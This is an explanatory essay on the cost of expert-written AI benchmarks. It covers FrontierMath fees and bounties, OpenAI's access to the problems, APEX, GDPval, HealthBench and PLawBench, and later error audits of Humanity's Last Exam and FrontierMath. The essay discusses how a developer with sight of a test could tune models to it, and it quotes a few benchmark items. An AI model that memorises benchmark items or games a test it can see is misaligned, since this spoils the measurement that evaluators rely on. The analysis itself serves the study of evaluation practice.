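### Turning research into a checkable answer

Every FrontierMath problem has a final answer that a program can check. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the model can run Python code while working on a problem, then submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. Software compares that answer with the stored one, so Epoch needs no human markers or rubric.

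Marking by software is cheap, but it makes the problems more expensive to write. Research mathematicians mostly produce proofs, which this software can't mark, so the writer has to find a question with one definite answer that a solver can reach only by doing the hard mathematics. Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician in Poznań who wrote a problem for the fourth tier, told Research in Poland (2025) that the answer was supposed to be a very large number so that a model could not guess it. A model that finds the right number by a shortcut or a numerical experiment still gets full marks.

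The problems also had to be new and stay off the internet. In its job advert, *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*, Epoch AI told writers not to put questions on Slack, Discord or Google Drive. Writers also had to review each other's problems for originality, difficulty and correctness before Epoch would include them.

### What Epoch offered its writers

The advert's description fits FrontierMath, though it doesn't name it. Epoch wanted up to three people with PhD-level mathematics and some programming. It offered full-time writers $2,000 a month, plus $300 for each of the easiest acceptable problems and up to $1,000 for each of the hardest. Epoch would judge difficulty by written criteria that it shared before anyone signed a contract.

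Epoch expected each full-time writer to contribute 30 to 100 problems over the four-to-six-month project and to earn about $10,000 a month. These figures are consistent, since someone who wrote 100 of the easiest problems in four months would earn $9,500 a month, as would someone who wrote 30 of the hardest in the same time. At 160 hours a month, the first writer would spend about 6 hours on each problem and the second about 21, including time spent reviewing other people's work.

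That comes to roughly $60 an hour, well below the $100 that GPQA paid. Each FrontierMath problem still cost more than a GPQA question because it took hours to write instead of half an hour.

The fee scale also affects which problems people choose to write. The top fee is a little over three times the bottom one, so a writer whose hardest problems take five times as long as the easy ones would earn more per hour by writing only easy ones, unless Epoch steered the work.

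### What the first 300 problems may have cost

Epoch has not published a budget for FrontierMath. In January 2025, a commenter on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* estimated the cost at $400,000 to $2 million, based on the advert for writers and another for a project lead. The commenter assumed about 1,000 problems, but Epoch delivered 300. At $300 to $1,000 per problem, the fees for 300 problems would total $90,000 to $300,000.

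The figure of 1,000 problems came from the second advert, Epoch AI's *Senior Mathematician, AI Benchmarking*. It offered $200,000 a year for a job expected to last seven months, or about $117,000 in all. The mathematician was to produce roughly 1,000 problems, from high-school competition to graduate level. The advert describes FrontierMath as a separate, related project, so the number of problems doesn't apply to it, though the salary is still a reasonable guide to what managing FrontierMath would cost.

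The table below repeats the commenter's three calculations with 300 problems and leaves the other assumptions alone, including a rounded $100,000 for the lead.

| Scenario | Other assumptions | Total for 1,000 problems | Total for 300 problems | Cost per problem delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $300 a problem, no full-time writers, no overhead | $400,000 | $190,000 | $633 |
| Medium | $500 a problem, ten full-time writers for three months, 30% overhead | $858,000 | $403,000 | $1,343 |
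| High | $1,000 a problem, 60 full-time writers for three months, 50% overhead | $2,190,000 | $1,140,000 | $3,800 |

The high scenario is hard to believe. It includes monthly payments totaling $360,000 for 60 full-time writers over three months. Even at the slowest advertised pace of five problems a month each, they would have produced 900 problems. The 60 contributors actually produced 300, an average of five each, so most of them must have been working part-time. If Epoch instead kept three full-time writers for six months, their monthly payments would total $36,000 and the high total would fall to $654,000, or $2,180 a problem.

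Even the low scenario is almost three times GPQA's $220 per question. A mid-range guess for the fees alone is $720 per problem, assuming Epoch paid $300 for each first-tier problem, $650 for each second-tier problem and $1,000 for each third-tier problem.

Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists OpenAI as a client for the development of FrontierMath but doesn't say how much OpenAI paid. According to the same page, Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and puts any profit into its public research. OpenAI therefore probably paid more than Epoch spent on the work.

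### $7,500 for a problem that o4-mini could not solve

By April 2025, o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model released that month, could solve around 20% of the FrontierMath problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, had begun collecting problems for the benchmark's fourth tier. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports that mathematicians would receive $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini could not solve. Contributors signed a nondisclosure agreement and could discuss the problems only on the messaging app Signal, in case an email ended up in a model's training data.

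The rewards cost at most $375,000, if all 50 problems earned one. That is more than the highest estimate of the total fees for the first 300 problems. The $375,000 doesn't include staff, computing or travel.

The written solution to Naskręcki's problem runs to 13 dense pages. He called it "my buried scientific work", meaning a result that the secrecy rules kept out of the journals. He thought a mathematician with a PhD would need at least a month just to find an approach. Writing a problem can be faster than solving it, because the writer starts from a result they already understand. If writing it took a week of full-time work, $7,500 would come to about $188 an hour. If it took a month, the rate would be about $47, less than Epoch's advert offered for ordinary problems. Neither figure includes the value of the research behind the problem or of the publication the writer gives up.

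Progress was slow, so Epoch AI invited 30 mathematicians to Berkeley on 17 and 18 May 2025 to finish the set. It paid a travel stipend and asked each participant to bring a problem built on a technique from their own research. Specialists in neighbouring fields then worked together on versions that the models could not solve. Five judges, one for each broad area of mathematics, assessed the results and chose a best problem. One criterion was how long they expected a problem to remain unsolved by AI.

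One of the judges, Ken Ono of the University of Virginia, gave o4-mini a number theory question that he considered a good PhD-level problem. The model spent two minutes on the literature, worked on a simpler version and produced a correct solution in about ten minutes. By the end of the weekend, the group had found ten problems that o4-mini could not solve.

Thirty people working for two days is 60 days of work, or six days for each of those ten problems. With eight-hour days, the reward of $7,500 per problem comes to about $156 an hour, not counting any time spent preparing at home. If travel averaged $1,500 a person, it would have added $45,000 and brought the cost of each problem to $12,000.

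Later in 2025, Nova-Math's *A New Frontier-Level Math Benchmark*, a project backed by the Korean government, advertised $36 for an easy problem, $72 for a medium one and $326 for one as hard as the hardest at the International Mathematical Olympiad. For a research-level problem that current AI could not solve, it offered $3,623, half of what Epoch had offered in the spring.

### How naming a model dates the price

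Naming o4-mini made the test clear to everyone and let writers try a problem on the model before spending more time on it. The model also ran quickly, which matters when 30 people are testing drafts over a weekend.

The $7,500 reward for a problem that defeated o4-mini has to be judged against the model's ability. Suppose each draft takes a mathematician 20 hours and one in three defeats the model. The mathematician then earns one reward for every 60 hours of work, or $125 an hour. If the organisers switched to a stronger model that only one draft in six defeated, the same reward would take 120 hours and pay $62.50 an hour, so they would have to raise it to $15,000 to keep the mathematician's expected pay the same. With an older model, they could have offered less and collected more problems, but o4-mini could already have solved many of them.

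Ono's number theory question, for example, earned nothing in May, but it might well have earned $7,500 if Epoch had been using one of the models from the previous autumn.

A finished set becomes less useful to the buyer as models improve, because models released that summer might solve problems that o4-mini could not solve in May. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that by the time it tested GPT-5 Pro, in autumn 2025, models had solved nine of the 48 private problems at least once. At $7,500 each, the 48 had cost up to $360,000, or about $9,200 for each of the 39 that remained unsolved. By September 2026, models had solved every problem in the tier at least once, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

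This doesn't mean the money was wasted, since a problem that no model can solve doesn't help to rank models. The tier was most informative after some models had begun to solve its problems and before most of them could. The reward, however, depended only on o4-mini failing the problem, not on how long the problem would stay useful. The judges did consider this when they chose the best problem. A buyer could go further and hold back part of every reward until the next generation of models has tried the problem, although writers would probably want more money for the risk.

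The terms also need to specify how many attempts the model gets. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time will fail a single attempt 70% of the time, but will fail five in a row only 17% of the time, so a writer with a borderline problem would much prefer a single attempt. The terms also need to specify the model's reasoning time and access to tools, since more of either can turn a failure into a success.

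Epoch relied on peer review to catch problems that the model got wrong only because the problems were faulty. Review did not catch every fault, and in June 2026 Epoch had to correct or remove 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

### Paying people to take the test

A score of 20% is hard to interpret without knowing how people would score. To find out, Epoch held a contest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in March 2025, with funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* promised $150 to every participant and $10,000 in prizes. About 40 strong undergraduates and subject specialists competed in eight teams. They had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems from the first three tiers and could use the internet, but not AI.

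Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* lists prizes of $1,000, $800 and $400. These add up to only $2,200, so they were probably amounts per team member. With five people on each winning team, the total would be $11,000, close to the advertised pool.

On the advertised terms, the contest cost about $16,000, or $700 for each of the 23 problems. Epoch may have paid roughly that much to have one problem written. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and o4-mini solved 22%. Eight problems, or 35%, were solved by at least one team.

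Those eight successes also helped validate the answers. When a team independently arrives at the same large number as the stored answer, that answer is very likely right. This check cost $2,000 per confirmed answer, compared with about $25 for an expert check in GPQA. The contest provided almost no evidence about the other 15 answers, because a team could easily fail to solve a sound problem. No team had specialists in all four advanced fields, and some FrontierMath problems take a specialist days.

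The contest was also a less useful human baseline than Epoch had hoped. Research-level problems made up 70% of the contest but only 40% of the full set. Adjusting for this raised the average team's score to about 30%, and the share solved by at least one team to 52%. But the same adjustment gave o4-mini 37%, when its measured score on the full set was 19%. Epoch thought the human level was between 30% and 50%. A tighter estimate would have required paying for more specialists, more time and a more representative sample of problems.

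### What OpenAI received

OpenAI's money bought more than a public test. The investor Nat Friedman had funded a pilot, and OpenAI then commissioned the 300 problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published in January 2025, sets out the terms:

- OpenAI owns all 300 problems.
- It can see the problems and their solutions, except for 50 held-out questions whose solutions Epoch keeps secret.
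- Epoch can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results.
- Epoch cannot give the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

OpenAI could therefore test its models on FrontierMath whenever it liked, while its competitors depended on Epoch. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2% in a test the company ran itself. Glazer said at the time that Epoch could not vouch for the result until it had tested o3 on held-out questions, which it was still preparing.

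The access is valuable even if OpenAI never trains a model on the problems. A developer can try two training methods on small models, score both on the test and keep the better one. After many rounds, its models may do better on the test than on other mathematics of the same difficulty. A competitor that gets a score only when Epoch publishes one can't do this. According to meemi, the Epoch contractor who wrote the LessWrong post, OpenAI's Nat McAleese denied that the company had used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3.

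Epoch first acknowledged OpenAI's support on the day o3 was announced, six weeks after presenting FrontierMath publicly. Many of the mathematicians learned of it only later. In a January post, the contractor complained that they had worked under strict secrecy rules, believing that the problems would stay with Epoch. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised. Besiroglu said that the contract had prevented Epoch from naming its funder until around the o3 launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. But Epoch's statement of terms shows that it could have told contributors that an AI company was paying, and it had told only some of them.

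Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Several people in the discussion wanted that in writing. One contributor was not sure even a written promise would help, because outsiders would struggle to check it and developers sometimes train on test data without noticing. Others objected that the promise did not cover using the problems to compare experimental models. Some contributors might have refused any fee to help an AI company improve its models.

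Not all of the mathematicians felt deceived. Lionel Levine had guessed from the beginning that the project had an industry sponsor, probably OpenAI. Levine drafted an email withdrawing from the project but never sent it, and later thought that staying had been the right decision.

The secrecy may also have kept the fees down. As meemi points out, many people will work for less at a charity-funded nonprofit than on a project for OpenAI. If the mathematicians would have asked OpenAI for 50% more, they unknowingly subsidised the company by $45,000 to $150,000 over 300 problems. The 50% figure is a guess, but it seems right that they would have asked for more, so FrontierMath's fees may understate what a company would pay to recruit the same people under its own name.

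In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer attacked the held-out questions themselves. He argued that because OpenAI could see the 50 problems, it could simply pay other mathematicians to solve them. Even at $5,000 a problem, five times Epoch's top fee for writing one, all 50 would have cost $250,000, which would not have stopped OpenAI. Romer is right that withholding only the solutions can't stop a company determined to cheat. But it does protect against accidents, such as a file of solutions getting into the training data, and there is no evidence that OpenAI did what Romer described.

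Epoch's terms for the fourth tier were better on both counts. Participants in the Berkeley meeting could read on its website that OpenAI was paying and would have access to most of the problems. This time Epoch also withheld both the statements and the solutions of 20 of the 48 private problems, which removes Romer's objection for those 20. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 held-out problems (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI could see (11%). The numbers are small, but if OpenAI's access had inflated the score, GPT-5 Pro should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see.

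## 2025: paying professionals to write whole work tasks and marking criteria

Each FrontierMath problem has one answer that a program can check. Most professional work instead produces something like a memo, a spreadsheet or a treatment plan, and two good ones can look quite different. In 2025, developers and evaluators began paying professionals to write whole tasks of this kind and the criteria for marking them.

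According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), academic tests and coding contests had helped improve models but often didn't match what people do at work. OpenAI responded with GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Mercor, which recruits professionals for AI developers, made a similar case for its AI Productivity Index, or APEX. In *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025), Fennelly, Vidgen and colleagues describe 200 cases split evenly between investment banking, management consulting, law and primary medical care.

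One of their sample cases concerns a musician who died in 2007. Her spouse wants legal advice about her albums, and the model has to write a memorandum of no more than 1,500 words from eight source documents. The rubric has 22 criteria, including recognising that the musician was an independent contractor and concluding that her albums were not "works made for hire", even though her contract called them that. A multiple-choice question could test the conclusion but not the reasoning behind it.

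### What a whole task adds to the bill

The brief alone takes longer to write than an exam question. An APEX brief averages about 2,000 characters, because the writer has to state the assumptions that a colleague could ask about. Matt Seck, a former Bank of America analyst who writes finance tasks for Mercor, has said that drafting such a brief would be more tedious than doing the work yourself.

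The writer also has to supply the files. An APEX case has about six source documents, and the experts made their own when they could not find suitable ones, as with patient records. About two-thirds of the tasks in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) need at least one reference file, and some need dozens. Every task also includes a professional's finished work for graders to compare with the models' work.

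Then someone has to write the marking criteria, or rubric, and reviewers have to check it as well as the brief. Mercor limited this expense by asking for a rubric only after reviewers had approved the brief. Its experts started 300 briefs and reviewers approved 200. If a brief with its files costs $600 and a rubric another $600, paying for both on all 300 would cost $1,800 per approved brief. Paying for rubrics only on the 200 approved briefs would cost $1,500.

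Another advantage of GDPval is that a stronger model released halfway through the project would not have forced OpenAI to throw away tasks it had already paid for. OpenAI's models screened submissions for problems such as missing files or work that looked too simple, but Patwardhan and colleagues describe no rule that a model had to fail the task. They measure how often graders prefer a model's work to a professional's.

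### About $2,500 for each APEX case

Mercor says it spent more than $500,000 on the first 200 cases, or about $2,500 each. That is more than twelve times the roughly $200 of expert time that went into a GPQA question. The total comes to about $86 for each of the 5,818 criteria, though it also covers the briefs and files.

Mercor interviewed candidates for 30 to 45 minutes, then gave the best of them a paid test of one to two hours in writing prompts and rubrics. Seventy-six experts, with an average of about seven years' experience, contributed at least one case each. Mercor dropped contributors who underperformed and promoted the best to reviewer.

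Mercor's website advertised average pay of $81 an hour across its projects, and more than $200 for senior experts. At $81, testing 76 people for two hours each would cost about $12,000. Even if three people took the test for each one who contributed, the total would be $37,000, or $185 per case. Vetting therefore accounts for only a small part of the $2,500.

At $81 an hour, $2,500 buys about 31 hours of work, and at $200 an hour it buys 12.5. Fennelly and colleagues estimate that an expert would need 3.5 hours to complete an average case, so Mercor paid for much more than completing each case once. Mercor did not break down the total, and some of the money may have gone to staff, software or the prominent advisers who helped design the tasks, including the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the cardiologist Eric Topol.

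Mercor also has a commercial interest in the figure. It sells expert labour, so it gains when AI developers believe that good tasks need expensive people. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, has said that evaluation and training use the same type of data, which makes APEX a showcase for something Mercor sells. But Mercor hires experts through its own platform and pays no outside recruiter's margin, so a customer ordering the same 200 cases could well pay more than $500,000.

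Foody, Nitski and Vidgen (2025) announced in *Expanding the AI Productivity Index (APEX)* that by December 2025 Mercor had doubled the held-out set to 400 cases and released another 100 publicly. They give no cost for the expansion. At the original price, the 300 new cases would have cost $750,000, but Mercor may have paid less because it already had vetted experts and working software. The new cases may also have been shorter. Foody and colleagues describe greater complexity and variety, but the average time a professional would need fell from 3.5 hours to a little over two and a half.

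### What a rubric saves in marking

A rubric is expensive to write, but it can make marking much cheaper. Fennelly and colleagues ran 23 models three times on each of the 200 cases, which required more than 400,000 pass-or-fail decisions. Paying people $81 an hour to spend one minute on each decision would have cost about $540,000, slightly more than the $500,000 Mercor reported for creating the cases.

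Three language models did the marking instead, deciding each criterion by majority vote. Their marks matched those of human experts 89% of the time overall and 84% in law. Some disagreements may be the experts' mistakes, because nobody reviewed the experts' marks.

For its main GDPval results, OpenAI had human graders compare unlabelled pieces of work on 220 of the tasks. It collected nine comparisons per task for each model. The first time a grader saw a task, grading took 109 minutes on average, which Patwardhan and colleagues value at $86. At that price, nine comparisons would cost $774 per task, or about $170,000 to test one model on all 220. The actual cost was probably lower, since a grader could rank several models' work in one sitting and would need less time on a familiar task.

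A rubric that cost less than $774 and let a program do the marking could recover its cost with the first model tested. OpenAI had its writers produce rubrics, and it built an automated grader that predicts which piece of work an expert would prefer. The grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. OpenAI still considered the grader too unreliable to replace experts.

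Automated marking also needs checking against experts' marks, which takes more expert time. For *PLawBench*, the Chinese set of legal-practice tasks, three legal experts marked answers to at least 10% of the questions in each area. The researchers compared these marks with those given by three models they were considering as automated markers. On legal consultations, Gemini 3 Pro's marks had a correlation of 0.86 with the experts' marks, compared with 0.47 for GPT-5.1's.

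### Estimating what OpenAI spent on GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues say only that OpenAI's experts were "well compensated". Wan and colleagues' estimate of $566,296, or $429 per task, covers only the reviews before release. Their formula implies 11,990 hours of reviewing, or 272.5 per occupation, at an average wage of about $47 an hour.

Five reviews at OpenAI's own figure of $86 each come to $430, almost exactly the same. This is weak confirmation, because both calculations multiply the same 109 minutes by ordinary wages for the relevant occupations.

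The 109 minutes is the weakest part of the estimate, because reviewing a new task differs from grading finished work. A generalist first checked that the task met the project's requirements, which probably took much less than 109 minutes. Someone from the occupation then judged whether a colleague could complete it with the material provided. A third reviewer went back and forth with the writer until the task was good enough, which could have taken far longer.

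The number of human reviews is also somewhat uncertain. The paper reports an average of five per task, but OpenAI includes model-based checks in its count of five rounds. If a model did one of the five, the estimate falls by a fifth, to about $453,000.

The estimate is probably still a lower bound because it leaves out the cost of writing the tasks. OpenAI's paper allows a rough guess at that cost. An average GDPval task would take a professional 8.6 hours, worth $391 at the median wage for the occupation. If OpenAI had paid for all of that work to be done from scratch, it would have spent another $517,000, for a total of $1.08 million, or $820 per task. Writers who adapted their earlier work would have needed less time, but they also had to write the request and prepare the files.

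The lower bound looks fairly safe once writing is included, because halving the assumed review time would still leave a cost of about $606 per task.

Ordinary wages are probably too low as well. OpenAI's experts had 14 years of experience on average, and their former employers included Goldman Sachs, Google and Massachusetts General Hospital. At Mercor's $81 an hour, the same reviewing and writing would cost about $1,435 per task, or $1.9 million in total. The guess of "millions" on Epoch AI's podcast therefore seems reasonable.

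None of these totals includes recruitment. OpenAI had at least five experts in each occupation, or at least 220 in all. It accepted fewer than one applicant in ten, so more than 2,200 people must have applied. Those who joined had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz.

Wan and colleagues had a reason to prefer a high estimate of GDPval's cost, since they were comparing GDPval with their own machine-written questions, which cost less than $1,000. But their estimate left out the writing time, which made the difference look smaller.

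### Doctors, scientists and Chinese lawyers

HealthBench tests how models respond in medical conversations, and its rubrics have no accompanying files. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, or about ten per conversation and 185 per physician.

Chen and colleagues call the cost of having experts write rubrics "prohibitive", but they don't give a figure for HealthBench's. If physicians needed five minutes per criterion and earned $100 an hour, writing the criteria would have cost about $405,000, or $81 for each of the 5,000 conversations. This estimate excludes the cost of reviewing the criteria and obtaining the conversations.

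For OpenAI's FrontierScience, 42 former olympiad medallists and national team coaches wrote more than 500 short-answer questions, about 12 each. A separate group of 45 scientists wrote more than 200 research problems with rubrics, between four and five each. Wang and colleagues describe the recruitment and review but don't say what anyone was paid.

Writing a research problem may have taken less than the three to five hours needed to solve one, because the writer chose a familiar subject. It may also have taken longer, because the writer had to produce a rubric and revise the problem if a model did too well. If writing took as long as solving and each of the two reviews took an hour, a problem would need five to seven hours of work. At GPQA's rate of about $100 an hour, it would cost $500 to $700.

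*PLawBench* does report a labour cost, and it is far lower, at about $14 a question. The 39 legal experts had all passed China's national legal qualification exam. One expert drafted a case and its reference answer, and a second reviewed it without knowing who had written it. Senior experts settled remaining disputes. Each question took about three hours of work, so the pay was roughly $5 an hour.

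At $14 each, all 850 questions would have cost about $12,000. Each question had about 15 criteria, so each criterion cost around a dollar, compared with $86 in APEX. The researchers say the pay matched market rates, but their figure is only a minimum. Professors from two universities also audited a fifth of the cases, and the figure may not include their time.

### How far country, profession and task length explain the spread

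The table compares the costs per task. The hours for APEX are $2,500 divided by Mercor's advertised average rate. GDPval appears twice, with and without the cost of producing the finished work.

| Question set | Who did the work | Hours paid for per task | Hourly rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PLawBench* | Chinese lawyers and doctoral candidates | 3 | $5 | $14 |
| HealthBench, criteria only | Physicians | 0.8 (assumed) | $100 (assumed) | $81 |
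| GDPval, review only | Professionals in 44 occupations | 9.1 | $47 | $429 |
| FrontierScience, research problems | Scientists | 5–7 (assumed) | $100 (assumed) | $500–$700 |
| GDPval, review and finished work | Professionals in 44 occupations | 17.7 | $46 | $820 |
| APEX | Bankers, consultants, lawyers and doctors | 31 | $81 | $2,500 |

An APEX case cost about 180 times as much as a *PLawBench* question. Hourly pay was about 17 times as high, and each case took about ten times as many hours.

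Lawyers worked on both sets, so much of the difference in pay is probably due to country. Seniority also matters, since Mercor's lawyers had worked at firms such as Latham & Watkins, while some of the Chinese experts were still doctoral candidates. Paying the Chinese team $81 an hour would raise the cost of a question to $243, still only a tenth of the price of an APEX case.

Profession makes a smaller difference. GDPval includes concierges and shipping clerks as well as lawyers and financial managers, which lowers its average wage, while APEX covers only four well-paid professions. A GDPval task would cost about three-quarters more at $81 an hour than at the current $46 average.

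Task length explains little of the difference in cost. A GDPval task would take a professional 8.6 hours on average and an APEX case 3.5, yet GDPval is cheaper on every estimate here. The work that went into preparing each task explains more. Mercor paid for almost nine hours of work for every hour a case would take to complete, compared with about two in the fuller GDPval estimate. If Mercor's experts earned $200 an hour, the nine hours would fall to between three and four.

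## 2025 to 2026: errors found after release and the cost of repair

Some questions turn out to have wrong answers after organisers have bought, reviewed and published them. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It had found some of the questions puzzling when it tested its agents on them.

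A team of chemists and biologists, using the company's research tools, compared the answers and the writers' explanations with published research. They checked only questions without images. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted the answers to 29% of these questions, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes such answers as incorrect or misleading.

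One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The stored answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which only five atoms have ever existed. Theory predicts that it would be a solid, and papers on the Earth's noble gases don't count it as terrestrial matter. Another question asks how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after opening in a sterile environment. The stored answer is one hour, but FutureHouse read the official standard as allowing an hour only for vials. An independent expert agreed that an ampoule should be used immediately.

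FutureHouse blamed the contest's incentives, since writers had to stump frontier models but reviewers didn't have to spend more than five minutes verifying an answer. The oganesson question fits this account well. A model that names a naturally occurring gas is marked wrong, and the question passes screening as a result.

An answer that conflicts with published papers may still be right, though. The contest accepted questions based on unpublished research, which may be more current than the published papers. FutureHouse also found no good source for the stored answer that adult snakeflies feed on nectar, but someone may have recorded it in an obscure paper.

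FutureHouse also released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set whose answers both people and AI tools had validated. Dropping 29% of a set that had cost $200 a question in prizes would raise the cost to $282 per remaining question.

### The organisers' reply

Phan and colleagues revised their paper in response. They ran another expert review, this time of biology, chemistry and health questions, and estimated a disagreement rate of about 18%. They argued that this rate was similar to those of other difficult, expert-written sets, and that physicians often disagree about complex health topics.

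Much of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from how the two teams decide which disputed answers to count as errors. The organisers calculated that their figure would rise to 25%, just below the bottom of FutureHouse's range, if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question. So the teams nearly agree on how many answers one expert would dispute. On the organisers' figures, about seven of every 25 disputed questions would survive a stricter rule, which is a good reason to get a second opinion before discarding a question.

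The comparison with other expert-written sets is less reassuring. Under the instructions to reviewers, each question should have one objectively correct answer. A question on which competent physicians disagree fails that standard, even if nobody has made a mistake.

The organisers paid the public to report errors, but many disputed answers evidently remained. The low return on checking may help explain this. Suppose 18% of answers are faulty, an expert needs an hour to check one, and each confirmed fault earns $100. An expert who checks questions at random will find a fault about every five and a half hours and earn about $18 an hour. Checking only the questions that already look suspicious would pay better, so obscure ones may never get a proper check.

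### Repairing the exam

A team at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, tried to fix the faulty questions as well as find them. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of work on all 2,500 public questions.

In the first stage, outside experts judged the question, the answer and the explanation separately. Several frontier models also made eight attempts at each question, to show where their answers differed from the stored one. Internal experts weighed both sets of results and passed a question only if they saw no problem in its wording or answer. Of the questions reviewed, 668, or 27%, passed unchanged.

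In the second stage, two outside teams independently proposed corrections to questions that looked repairable. Internal experts then chose one of the corrections or combined them, without changing what the question was meant to test. This produced 1,143 revised questions, or 46% of the exam. The remaining 689 are still uncertain, and each is labeled with the kind of specialist who could settle it.

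These counts don't mean that 73% of the exam had wrong answers. Ten of the team's 19 defect types concern the explanation, and one of those is merely redundant steps. The team also attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can check an answer reliably. It put questions from fields with less settled standards in the uncertain group as a precaution.

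The change in model scores gives a better idea of how many questions had serious faults. Eight models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on average when they took the repaired exam. They gained 30 to 40 points on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. If nearly all the overall gain came from those questions, then those questions made up 18% to 33% of the questions compared. That is more than the 15.4% disagreement the organisers estimated for the whole public set.

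The gain in models' scores is not independent proof that the repairs are right. Some of the evidence for the repairs came from models, and changing an answer to match typical model output will raise scores even if the new answer is wrong. Experts made the final decision, which reduces this risk but probably does not eliminate it.

At an American rate of $100 an hour, such a repair would cost roughly $593,000, more than the original prize pool. This assumes one hour of expert time for every question in the first stage and three more for every revised question, one for each outside team and one for the final decision, for a total of 5,929 hours. The repair would add $327 to the price of each of the 1,811 questions that passed or were repaired. At the $5 an hour that *PLawBench* paid its Chinese legal experts, it would cost about $30,000.

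### How FrontierMath's error rate went from 5% to 42%

FrontierMath was reviewed more carefully than Humanity's Last Exam, and its errors took longer to come out. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported at launch that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. Other reviewers then checked a random sample and found errors in about one problem in 20. Epoch planned to expand its expert reviews and the bounties it paid for errors.

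For the next year and a half, Epoch AI fixed faults as they turned up. In January 2026, it found errors affecting two problems in the fourth tier. The marking program was at fault for one, so Epoch could re-mark answers it had on file, and found that five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. The other problem was worded incorrectly, so Epoch had to give the corrected version to every model that had scored above 10%. The tier has only 48 private problems, so each is worth about two percentage points.

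Epoch also found a mistake in one of its public sample problems. Several models had correctly answered the problem as written, but their answer differed from the one on file.

On 11 May 2026 Epoch announced that the trouble was much more widespread. An AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch thought most of the flags were valid, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. People then reviewed the problems thoroughly, and version 2 came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes "small but critical errors" in 42% of the original problems. Epoch AI gives the counts:

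| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors | Left in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 338 |

The final count is higher than the one-third Epoch reported in May, so the work after the announcement found new faults as well as confirming those already flagged.

If 42% of the problems in the 2024 sample were faulty too, the second reviewers caught only about one fault in eight. This is a rough estimate, because the sample came from an earlier version of the set and Epoch may have become stricter about what it counted as an error. But a mathematician reviewing someone else's long solution can easily accept a plausible step without reworking it, so a second reviewer's approval may be much less useful than a second solution.

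By repairing most of the faulty problems, Epoch saved most of the money it had spent on writing them. It had to remove five (4%) of the faulty problems in the first three tiers and seven (37%) of those in the fourth. If Epoch paid the full $7,500 for each of the seven, it lost $52,500 in rewards. The five from the lower tiers probably cost it less than $5,000 in fees.

Replacing the 135 corrected problems would have cost about $179,000, assuming $7,500 for each fourth-tier problem and a mid-range fee of $720 for the others. Epoch could have spent up to $1,323 per problem on repairs, or about 13 hours of work at $100 an hour, before buying new ones became cheaper. The real limit is higher, because some of the new problems would have been faulty too.

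OpenAI, which had paid for the original problems, also paid for audit work. Epoch AI lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its 2026 projects for OpenAI but gives no amount. Epoch sometimes omits projects under $30,000 from that list, so the audit probably cost at least that much, or $86 per original problem. The same page records a $70,000 grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) in March 2025 for improving FrontierMath. Some or all of the grant may have gone to the human contest held that month.

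A developer that pays for corrections to a test of its own models has an interest in the result. The corrections here raised all models' scores and left the rankings much the same, but there was a new leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

### Why screening lets errors through

Screening keeps faulty questions along with hard ones. As models improve, they solve more of the sound questions, so faulty ones make up a larger share of those still unsolved.

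In an example with invented numbers, writers submit 10,000 questions, and 5% have a wrong answer on file. The screening models fail to match the answer on file for 95% of the 500 faulty questions and 10% of the 9,500 sound ones. So 475 faulty questions and 950 sound ones pass, and a third of the questions that pass have wrong answers. Now suppose the writers' error rate stays the same, but better models fail on only 2% of the sound questions. Only 190 sound questions then pass alongside the same 475 faulty ones, and 71% of the questions that pass have wrong answers.

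Expert checks can lower these rates, but more checks are needed as models improve. The table is based on the assumptions that an expert agrees with 75% of sound answers and 25% of faulty ones, which roughly fits GPQA's results, and that organisers drop any question an expert disputes.

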